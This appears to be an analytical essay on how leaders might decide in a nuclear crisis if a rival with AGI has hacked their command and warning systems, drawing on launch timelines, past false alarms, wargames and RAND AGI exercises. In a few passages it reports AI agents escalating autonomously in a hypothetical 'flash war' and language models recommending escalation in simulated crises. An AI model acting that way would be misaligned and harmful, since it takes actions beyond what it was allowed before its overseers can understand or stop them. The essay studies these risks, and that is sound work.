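| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of the missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
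| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check that the order is genuine and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |

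The president hears the options before radars have confirmed an attack, because the two independent sources that American officers rely on, satellites and radars, report several minutes apart. Satellites detect missiles while their engines are burning, and radars track them later in flight (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*).

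Blair allows the president up to seven minutes for deliberation. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, estimates two or three minutes at best. The time available depends largely on how long the missiles take to launch and get clear. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), gives about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reach high altitude. In Blair's schedule, the last missile leaves its silo about ten minutes after the decision. All of these figures are estimates, because no president has ever had to make this decision.

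The president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of military advisers or Congress, and neither can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Blair notes that advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, even in exercises, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The launch order is about half the length of a tweet. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) notes that nobody can recall the missiles after launch. Blair also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

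Most of this hurry is due to the silo missiles, which can't be moved to escape an attack. Wright and colleagues explain that the Air Force put them on constant high alert in the early 1970s, when Soviet missiles became accurate enough to destroy them. The Air Force now has 400 of them. On Blair's schedule, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first Russian warheads have landed. A president who let the deadline pass would probably lose many of the silo missiles but could still retaliate.

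Congress ordered a study of this time pressure, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) carried out for the Institute for Defense Analyses. They think the pressure to launch would be high only during a massive attack on American nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They still want to keep the option of launching quickly, because an attacker who can't be sure of catching the missiles in their silos is less likely to try. Wright and colleagues would abolish this option because they think the danger of launching on a false alarm outweighs any benefit. The two sides disagree about whether a mistaken launch is more likely than a surprise attack that only this option would deter.

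Missiles from a nearby submarine would arrive much sooner. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) gives a flight time of about 13 minutes for one type of Soviet submarine missile flying 2,300 kilometres, and 13 to 15 minutes for another flying 2,700 to 3,000. On Blair's schedule, the president would still be deliberating when these missiles landed. A missile on a flatter path would arrive even sooner. The CIA thought that Soviet missiles would need extensive changes to fly such a path, but Gronlund and Wright calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (1992) that existing American and former Soviet missiles could fly it and hit bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away. Hitting hardened targets such as silos would require a warhead that could manoeuvre. Fast submarine attacks are therefore a greater threat to aircraft and leaders than to silos. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack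 on the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time.

All these details concern the United States. The hacked state might be Russia or China, whose procedures may differ.

### A deadline made of beliefs

If investigators find hostile software on a server that relays launch orders, but no missiles are in the air, nothing physical forces leaders to decide within half an hour, or even within a week. But Chambers and colleagues warn that a president who thought the command system was fragile might feel pressure to order a strike before it got worse. They were thinking mainly of a system under attack, but discovering an intruder could also make the system seem fragile.

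How much time leaders think they have depends on their guess about how fast they are losing control. If ministers think there is a 5 per cent chance each day of losing contact with their missile crews, the chance that they will have lost it reaches 50 per cent in about two weeks. If they think the daily chance is 50 per cent, it takes one day. Investigators cannot measure the daily chance. Discovering a second infected server might move ministers from the first estimate to the second within an hour, even if both infections were a year old and the danger had not changed that day.

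The "use them before we lose them" argument also applies only if leaders still have control of their weapons and will soon lose it. If the intruder can already block launch orders, a hurried order will not get through, and if the intruder has no prospect of blocking them, there is no reason to hurry. Leaders would also need to know roughly when they will lose control. A cabinet that has just found an unexplained program will rarely know any of this.

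Leaders can also postpone this kind of deadline, unlike a missile's arrival. Engineers can disconnect the infected server, commanders can send more submarines to sea or bombers to other airfields, and couriers can carry instructions that would otherwise go over the network. Each day gained gives investigators more time to find out whether the original fear was justified. But these measures also carry risks, because disconnected leaders know less and dispersed forces can look as if they are about to attack. An adviser who tells the cabinet it must decide by midnight should therefore have to explain what will happen at midnight and why nothing can delay it.

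Because AI can advance so fast, claims that little time is left are harder to dismiss. A leader in the middle of the crisis can't tell whether the "point of no return," as Miles Brundage calls it in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is really close or only seems close.

### A missile warning on hacked sensors

If a missile warning comes in during the search for the intruder, leaders face the physical deadline and the imagined one at once. They have half an hour at most to decide how much to trust sensors that someone else may control.

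Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change their minds. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks at the screens, that an attack is under way in a given half-hour. Let h be the chance that the sensors show an attack if there is one, and f the chance that they show an attack if there isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

After an all-clear, the chance that an attack is nevertheless under way is

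p·(1 − h) / (p·(1 − h) + (1 − p)·(1 − f))

All the inputs in the table are assumptions. For sound sensors, f is 1 in 100,000 per half-hour, or about one serious false alarm every six years. For hacked sensors, the intruder has a 30 per cent chance of hiding a real attack, and a false attack appears in 1 of every 100 half-hours.

| Situation | p | h | f | Chance of attack after an alarm | Chance of attack after an all-clear |
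|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, sound sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Crisis, sound sensors | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Crisis, hacked sensors | 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 1 in 100 | 6.5% | 1 in 3,300 |
| Crisis, hacked sensors, leaders expect an attack | 1 in 50 | 70% | 1 in 100 | 59% | 1 in 160 |

The first two rows differ only in how likely an attack seemed beforehand, yet after the same alarm the chance of a real attack is 9 per cent in one and 99 per cent in the other. Chambers and colleagues report that American warning officers already consider the international situation when judging whether a warning is false. This protects against false alarms in quiet times but makes them more convincing in a crisis.

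In the third row, the hack has made the alarm nearly worthless, because most alarms would now be false. An all-clear is also less reassuring, since it reduces the estimated danger by a factor of just over three, compared with a hundred when the sensors haven't been hacked. In the fourth row, the leaders take the intrusion itself as a sign that an attack is coming. Even after an all-clear, they think an attack is more likely than the leaders in the third row did before seeing any sensor readings.

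The figure for false alarms, f, is the weakest of these assumptions. The hacking state itself has little reason to fake a missile attack, since doing so could provoke a real nuclear response. A false alarm would more probably come from a third party, a risk that Chambers and colleagues mention, from malware that accidentally disrupted the system, or from engineers hastily repairing it. If f were 1 in 1,000, the alarm in the third row would mean a 41 per cent chance of attack. Because nobody can check f, leaders could get almost any answer between "probably false" and "about even", depending on the value they assume.

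A sensor that the intruder has certainly not reached would help much more than further study of the hacked ones. Suppose the leaders in the third row also have a clean radar that works independently of the other sensors, with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing one when there is none. If the radar confirms the alarm, the chance of attack rises from 6.5 per cent to 98 per cent. If it shows nothing, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent. But it would be hard to be certain that the radar is clean, and on Blair's schedule the radars report only 10 to 15 minutes after launch.

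Hacked sensors can make a mistaken launch more or less likely, depending on what leaders do when they are unsure. If they wait, an alarm they distrust is less dangerous than one they trust, and Schneider's wargames suggest that doubt mostly slows people down. The danger is greater if leaders have already decided to fire unless someone can reassure them, because no one can give them that reassurance when the sensors can't be trusted.

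### Four false alarms, and the checks that caught them

Early-warning systems have given false alarms without being hacked. Chambers and colleagues mention American false alarms in 1979 and 1980. There are two other well-known cases, one in the Soviet Union and one in Russia.

| Date | What went wrong | How long it lasted | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A test scenario simulating a Soviet attack ran on the live American warning system | About six minutes | Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had seen nothing |
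| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip put changing numbers of missiles on American screens | Minutes, with a repeat three days later | Command posts had different numbers, and the sensors had detected no launches |
| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles | Stanislav Petrov decided within about five minutes but, by his later account, could not be sure for more than 20 | He doubted that an attack would start with five missiles, and ground radars saw nothing |
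| 25 January 1995 | Norway's notice of a research rocket never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought it might be a submarine missile | Several minutes | Radar tracking showed it heading away from Russia |

During a false missile warning in 1979, fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president aboard. During another in 1980, bomber crews started their engines. Chambers and colleagues point out that officers have correctly identified every false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision about nuclear weapons. That is reassuring, although the 1995 alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

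The check that worked in 1979, telephoning radar crews who could see their own raw data, would probably still work if an intruder had reached only the central computers. A forged attack would look much like the test scenario did, and the crews could contradict it. The check would fail if the intruder had also altered the data at the radar station, or could cut or fake the call. AI can already imitate voices well, so officers would need some way to confirm who was speaking.

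A broken chip caused the 1980 false alarm, and the error was obvious because different screens showed different numbers of missiles. A competent forger would make the numbers match. Petrov reasoned that five missiles were too few for a real attack, but an intruder could show hundreds. His reasoning might not even apply in a crisis over AGI. A small attack on command centres would make sense for a state that thought it had already disabled the rest of its rival's forces by hacking, so an officer could not dismiss five missiles as too few.

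The 1995 alarm might not have happened if Norway's notice of the launch had reached the right people. An intruder with access to ministry email could delete such a notice or delay it by a day. Faking the rocket's path would be harder, because it would mean altering radar data while the rocket was in flight.

The last check is to wait until the missiles should have landed, and an intruder can't remove it. Any government with submarines at sea can wait, but if the attack is real, it will lose whatever the missiles hit.

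Discovering an intrusion also undermines the check of asking whether the international situation makes an attack plausible, even if the hackers have not tampered with any sensor. During the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995, a surprise attack seemed unlikely. Tensions were higher during Petrov's false alarm in September 1983, because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. A duty officer who has just heard that a rival with AGI is inside the command network has much more reason than Petrov had to believe a warning of attack.

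### Acting faster, or letting others act

Governments short of time can let machines respond first, let subordinates decide, or make retaliation partly automatic. Cortino and Murphy describe the requirement that American nuclear forces always be able to fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise. Each of these methods makes it more certain that the forces can fire on the president's order, but less certain that they won't fire without it.

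In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do serious harm before people can understand what is happening or stop it. He takes the name from the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss, all in well under an hour. The exchange helped end the fall by pausing futures trading for five seconds, but no comparable body can pause two hostile militaries.

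In a crisis over hacked systems, automated responses would probably begin with cyber defence. The hacked state's software might detect the intruder and attack the servers it came from. The hacking state's AI agents might treat this as the start of a wider attack and disable the radars they had been told to guard against. By the time leaders spoke, radars would be down and automated systems would have made several moves on their behalf, though none would have launched a nuclear weapon. Brundage adds that hotlines may be too slow for this unless governments prepare in advance, and that AI systems may not be deterred in the way people are. He argues by analogy with markets and cites no military case, but this kind of escalation requires only that both sides have fast systems with rules to retaliate.

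Pre-delegation protects a state against the loss of its leaders. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower secretly authorized several senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. American practice has since become much stricter. Chambers and colleagues write that a president can delegate this authority in theory, but is expected to keep tight control and so must approve a specific nuclear strike in unusual detail.

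Such authority is dangerous when an intruder is in the network, because it takes effect when communications fail, and hackers can make them fail. A commander who hears nothing from the capital has to decide whether a bomb or a piece of software has cut the line. Suppose 20 commanders hold the authority, and during a blackout each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the country is under nuclear attack. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 18 per cent. Requiring several commanders to agree would reduce the danger, but they would need working communications to reach agreement.

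The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers, whose accounts differ. In the usual version, leaders switch it on during a crisis. It then monitors Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, radiation and ground tremors, and checks whether it can still reach the General Staff. If it detects explosions and cannot reach the General Staff, it passes launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. They can fire command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The United States had a similar rocket for broadcasting orders, but Cortino and Murphy describe it only as a backup for leaders who had no other way to transmit them.

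Perimeter was partly meant to give leaders more time. A Soviet leader who doubted a warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he was killed. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) sets out a more ambitious case for full automation, which goes back to Schelling. If a machine is certain to retaliate and the enemy knows it, the enemy gains nothing by testing whether leaders would retaliate themselves. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could hardly have deterred anyone in this way.

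The case against automation is that a machine will also carry out its instructions in situations its designers did not foresee. Johnson lists false data and forged attacks among the ways an automated system could fail. An intruder could fairly easily produce one of Perimeter's conditions, silence from the General Staff, but faking explosions on several kinds of sensor would be much harder. If an intruder managed both, the decision to launch would rest with the officers in the bunker, who would know little about what was happening outside. Soviet leaders reportedly considered and rejected a version without these officers.

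### Why leaders keep the decision, and why they may still have less time

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch. Nobody could trust such a machine unless it could resist false data from enemies, which engineers have found very hard to achieve. It would also have no past nuclear wars between armed rivals to learn from. The political obstacles are even greater. Elected leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and voters would not forgive them for trying. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Armed forces also see little need for such a machine, because most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more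 than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

This argument is persuasive about leaders who expect to be alive to decide. It is less persuasive about leaders who fear the first missile will kill them, since they would be giving up a decision they did not expect to be able to make. That fear led to Perimeter, and a rival with AGI inside the command network could revive the fear. But even Perimeter left the last step to people, which supports the article's main claim.

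Humans can still have less time to decide if everything around them gets faster. An AI Frontiers article gives the example of hypersonic gliders, which ride up on a rocket and then steer towards the target at great speed. It says they cut the time for a decision from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to under 10, because they get much closer before anyone detects them. It adds that people under such pressure tend to fix on their first ideas, including bad ones that hours of argument might have exposed.

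The single-digit figure is probably too pessimistic for a glider launched from the other side of the world. Its rocket burns as hot as any other, so infrared satellites should see it within about a minute. But gliders fly lower than ordinary warheads, so ground radars detect them later, and because they can turn, officers can't be sure where they are going. Much of the lost time therefore comes from the delay in radar confirmation. If a state with hacked satellites waited for its radars to check whether an alarm was real, it might find out only a few minutes before impact.

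## What past crises and wargames show about panic

Leaders who think they are losing control of their nuclear weapons might panic, but past crises and wargames give mixed evidence about how likely that is. In 1914, stress seems to have narrowed the choices European leaders could see. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet leaders grew more careful as the danger increased. In a wargame with 580 players, teams that feared hackers in their own nuclear command systems, and had no way to hack back, never used nuclear weapons. None of this evidence involves AGI, and most published exercises that include AGI are about other kinds of crisis.

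### What counts as panic

Leaders are panicking when their attention narrows, they consider fewer options than they could, and they act faster than the facts require. A frightened minister who still asks what would happen if the cabinet waited until morning is not panicking. Neither is a president who decides in five minutes because missiles will land in ten minutes.

Panic in this sense is a way of deciding, and it can lead to almost any decision. A panicking cabinet might launch its missiles, surrender, or disconnect the networks it needs to command its own forces. A calm cabinet might also launch if it compared striking with waiting and concluded that waiting was worse. Acton thinks the mere fear of cyber operations could create pressure to use weapons before losing them, and that pressure can affect people who are thinking clearly.

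The difference between panic and a reasoned decision to strike matters because extra time mainly helps with panic. Leaders who rushed may change their minds overnight, but those who reasoned their way to a strike probably won't unless they learn something new. Outsiders may be unable to tell which happened, because leaders who panicked and leaders who wanted a war both tend to say afterwards that they had no choice.

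### Stress, groups and misreading

In *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972) and earlier articles, the political scientist Ole Holsti looked for signs of stress among leaders in the weeks before the First World War. He drew on a project that coded thousands of their statements from Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain. As the crisis intensified, the leaders wrote more about time pressure and the immediate future. They also came to believe that their own options were closed but that their rivals still had several.

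If each government in a crisis believes that it has few options and its rival has many, each waits for the other to back down. A hacked state's leaders could easily come to believe this, since they may feel they have one option left while assuming that a rival with AGI can do whatever it likes.

Military plans caused some of the narrowing in 1914. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II cancelled an order for general mobilisation after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II. His ministers and generals persuaded him to restore it the next day, partly because they thought that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would wreck the plan for mobilising against Germany. On 1 August Wilhelm asked whether his own army could march only against Russia, and his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it was impossible, as he would have told a calmer emperor. The American players in RAND's exercise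 on rogue agents had a similar problem when they wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but nobody had a plan for it.

A serious weakness of the 1914 evidence is that officials often write to justify themselves, so a statement that war was unavoidable does not show that its writer believed it. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders deliberately risked a European war, and many historians accept that some of them preferred to fight before Russia finished expanding its army in about 1917. To that extent, 1914 is less an example of panic than of the preventive motive, which a state facing a rival's AGI would also have.

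In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the Yale psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a close-knit group may value agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. His best-known case is the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, opposed the invasion in private memos but said little in the meetings. Later laboratory experiments gave the theory only partial support. The psychologist Roderick Kramer, using records Janis had not seen, blamed the decision more on Kennedy's political calculations than on groupthink.

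Even if Janis overstated his case, hacking would create the small, insulated groups he warned about. A president who suspects that someone is reading the government's email will probably discuss the crisis with as few people as possible, in person. That keeps the discussion secret, but it also excludes engineers who could explain, for example, that an infected server does not carry launch orders.

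Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), described errors that people make even without stress or group pressure, so keeping leaders calm would not remove them. People fit new information to what they already believe. They see a rival as more unified and calculating than it is, and they underestimate how threatening their own actions look to others. In a hacked country, a power cut, a missed telephone call and a strange program on a server might have three unrelated causes, but officials who already suspect an attack would tend to see one plan. They would also be slow to believe that a company's agents had acted without their government's knowledge.

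### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that American aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. That day he leaned towards bombing them, but he and his advisers debated in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade. He stayed away from some of the meetings so that people would speak more freely, and the advisers split into groups that criticised each other's plans. Many of them had also advised him on the Bay of Pigs. Janis used the missile crisis as his main example of a group avoiding groupthink. Holsti contrasted it with 1914 because Kennedy and Khrushchev both tried to slow events down and leave the other a way out.

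Kennedy and Khrushchev also held back on the most dangerous day, 27 October. A Soviet missile crew in Cuba, acting without Moscow's permission, shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed that the United States would bomb the missile site responsible if this happened, but he decided to wait. Fidel Castro had urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded Cuba, and Khrushchev rejected the idea. The next day he agreed to withdraw the missiles.

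The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that leaders can stay careful in a nuclear crisis, but their caution depended on having time. If Kennedy had been forced to act on the first day, he would probably have ordered an air strike. His advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion.

The nearest thing to panic took place on a Soviet submarine, B-59, far from either leader. Also on 27 October, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The crew was overheated and exhausted and had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, until other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other participants dispute parts of this account. If it is roughly right, the person most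 likely to panic was a commander who had a nuclear weapon and no communications. A commander with pre-delegated authority would be in the same position after a hack.

Kennedy had advantages that a hacked state's leaders would lack. The Soviet leadership did not know he had found the missiles until he spoke on 22 October, whereas an intruder might learn within minutes that it had been discovered. Kennedy's analysts could use aerial photographs to count the missiles, estimate when they would be ready to fire, and later confirm that they were leaving. Investigators looking for malware would have no such photographs, and the hacking state could not physically remove its AGI as the Soviet Union removed its missiles.

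### The 580-player wargame

Historical cases show how leaders behaved when nobody was known to have hacked their nuclear forces. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that tested how people might react to hacking. Its 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six, and each team played the cabinet of an invented country called Our State. The players came from universities, armed forces, governments and companies. About 71 per cent were American, 56 per cent had at least 15 years' professional experience, and 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

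Our State and its neighbour, Other State, have equal military and economic power, and both have nuclear weapons. In the opening scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, and claims the region. It threatens to defend its claim by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

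Every team also learned from two handouts whether it had an exploit against Other State's NC3 and whether Other State had one against Our State's. Either exploit would probably stop its victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Schneider and her colleagues made the exploits more powerful than they thought realistic, because players who ignored a powerful exploit would presumably ignore a weaker one too.

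The researchers gave teams an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither so that they could compare three theories. If fear of hacking leads to nuclear war, the vulnerable teams should be the quickest to use nuclear weapons. If uncertainty makes people cautious, those teams should hold back. If overconfidence is the main danger, teams with an exploit should be the most aggressive. Each team wrote a plan and chose from 16 actions, and the players then explained their reasons in individual surveys.

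| What the team had | Nuclear alert, opening scenario | Used its exploit, opening scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent of teams did, and all of those teams had an exploit. Almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit put their forces on alert in the second scenario, while the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

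Players on the vulnerable teams mostly said that doubt had held them back. Among those without an exploit, 60 per cent in the opening scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. No team cited fear of being hacked in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons. The taboo against nuclear use also seems to have been strong. One player acting as head of government pushed for a nuclear attack and reported being "overruled and impeached" by the team.

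The exploit had the opposite effect. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included hacking its NC3. Nineteen combined the hack with other attacks, such as air strikes. Many players thought hacking was less likely to escalate the crisis because it was covert. Over 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit in the second scenario included one in their plans anyway. Players were also too optimistic about defence, and many vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw even though their handout said it was unclear how to do so.

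Fear of hacking did create a slower danger. Many vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or wanted to automate retaliation, partly to convince Other State that hacking would not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, so a hack that killed nobody could start a nuclear war. Other teams wrote of "dead hand" orders. These choices do not look much like panic, because the players had a plan to protect their deterrent and accepted a higher risk of accidental use in return.

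### How far the wargame applies to a rival with AGI

The hacking state most resembles the wargame teams that had only an exploit, which used nuclear weapons most often. This evidence suggests the greater danger is that the state with AGI becomes overconfident. Players trusted an exploit they knew only from a few lines on a handout. Leaders whose AGI had already broken into a rival's networks would have better reasons for confidence, and might more easily forget that nobody can test a disarming strike.

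Comparing the hacked state to the teams with only a vulnerability understates the danger. Russia, China and the United States all have skilled hackers, so a hacked state might think it could hit back at its rival's NC3. That would put it closer to the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. In the second scenario, 92 per cent of those teams used their exploit and 11 per cent used nuclear weapons. One team explained that it had to assume its own NC3 was compromised, so it would attack Other State's to buy time.

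The groups were also small. The 115 teams were in four groups, an average of about 29 each, and some teams played only the opening scenario. If 25 teams with only a vulnerability played the second scenario, they would have about a one in twenty chance of showing no nuclear use even if the true rate were 11 per cent. The result makes a general rush to nuclear weapons unlikely, but it does not rule out a rate that would be alarming in a real crisis.

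The biggest gap is that the players had no preventive reason to strike. Other State was their equal and would presumably remain so, whereas a rival with AGI would be getting stronger. When Schneider and her colleagues asked how a stronger or weaker opponent would have changed the players' plans, at least 40 per cent said they would have done more hacking. In the opening scenario, most also thought inequality would make conventional attack more attractive. The researchers did not run the game with unequal states to test these answers.

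The handout may also have made restraint easier. According to the handout, the exploit would cut off Our State's ability to launch, and some players concluded that there was no point in trying. Leaders who thought they could launch today but not next week would be under more pressure. They would also be tired and have to respond to a rival who kept making moves. The game took about three hours and had no live opponent, and its players knew that nobody would die. They still understood the scenario better than people who only read about it. In an online version, 97.5 per cent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who took an identical survey.

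Real leaders might be more cautious for that reason. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of 26 American wargames in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that experienced officials and officers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Proud Prophet, an American exercise of 1983, was an exception. According to Paul Bracken, who took part, players who followed existing strategy made limited nuclear strikes, and the simulated war escalated until it had killed hundreds of millions of people. Leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons may therefore not last once one has been used.

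### Whether people see hacking as grounds for nuclear use

*Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, reports a survey experiment on how Americans judge hacking compared with other attacks. Schneider's slides, published by NSI (2018), show a design with nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, combining three means (hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) with three effects (economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout). Kreps and Schneider found less support for retaliation by force, such as air strikes, after a hack that killed people than after a bombing with the same effects, so people were not judging the attacks by harm alone. They call this kind of difference a firebreak because it makes a conflict less likely to spread from one kind of weapon to another.

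The experiment supports restraint, but it tested public opinion on air strikes after an attack on a power plant. That is very different from a president's decision about whether to use nuclear weapons after an intrusion into NC3. Leaders also cannot count on the public to oppose nuclear use. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, reports a survey of Americans about destroying a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear option when it was as likely to work as conventional weapons, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work.

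Official doctrine allows nuclear retaliation in more cases than the survey might suggest. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2018 said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack, including an attack on nuclear command and warning systems. Russia's published principles of 2020 allow nuclear use after an attack on critical sites that would undermine its nuclear forces' ability to respond. Governments word such statements to deter attacks, so the statements do not show what leaders would do.

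Past cyberattacks have seldom led to violence. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) list the main evidence, including databases of cyber incidents, studies of Ukraine and Stuxnet, and several wargames. Schneider and her colleagues conclude that such research has found little or no sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. But most of the incidents were spying or limited sabotage, and no nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have found a rival inside its launch system.

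Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that hacking can act as a "pressure release" when relations are fairly peaceful, because it lets states compete without bombing each other, but that in an acute crisis the same abilities can push states towards war. If so, the reassuring record from calm years is a poor guide to a crisis over AGI.

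Leaders might also want a response that the public can see. In three American wargames described by The Republic of Agora (2025), players agreed that recovery at home came first but disagreed about whether the public needed to see a sharp retaliation abroad. They also struggled to decide what response would be proportionate. One player argued that nobody would know about a covert or cyber response, and that Americans would want something physical. A leader under that pressure may reject the options least likely to escalate because voters would never hear of them.

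### Exercises that include AGI

RAND ran nine simulated AGI crisis scenarios a total of 52 times within about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to its researcher Rich Girven. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The published reports describe players' discussions but do not measure how often each group chose a particular action, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour than the 580-player wargame. The RAND games do have the advantage that some of their players had held senior government posts.

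In the exercise on rogue agents, the United States was in the position of the hacked state. Smith and colleagues report that players who were unsure whether more attacks were coming favoured more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action would cause disruption. In the 580-player wargame, by contrast, uncertainty made people hold back. One likely reason is that RAND's players had already suffered a deadly attack and were worried about the next one, while the other players had only heard that an exploit existed.

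But RAND's players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They asked for better evidence about who had carried out the attack. None of the seven main issues in the report concerned nuclear weapons. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

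The Two Moonshots exercise dealt more directly with the fear of a rival's AGI. Players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to get AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Predd and colleagues report that players felt they had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Players who saw an advantage in being first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

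Bypassing normal procedures can be a sign of panic, but it can also be sensible if those procedures are too slow. Whether the players bypassed them depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. A cabinet could therefore act too fast because its members disagreed about what AGI means, even if none of them panicked.

Other recent exercises have dealt with AI and hacking but not with a rival that has AGI. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, had members of Congress play the US government against Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine (CSIS, *Red Kraken*). Defense One (2026), covering a July exercise for lawmakers, reports that some of the simulated attacks caused disruption at once, while others seemed designed to preserve access for later. Players had to decide whether moving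 American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. A state that finds hackers in its systems who have not yet attacked faces a similar dilemma.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who used a powerful AI model for cyberattacks. The exercises are of limited help here because criminals have no nuclear arsenal to fear and no government to negotiate with. No published exercise appears to have had a nuclear-armed state's cabinet discover a rival's AGI and an intrusion into its own NC3 at the same time.

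### What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also simulated nuclear crises with AI systems in place of human players. These simulations measure how AI advisers might behave and are not evidence about human leaders. They still matter because a cabinet short of time might ask an AI system what to do.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that five language models, all now long out of date, tended to escalate conflicts in a simple simulation. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to the summary of that study in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were more aggressive than the experts, and their behaviour changed a good deal when the researchers reworded the scenario.

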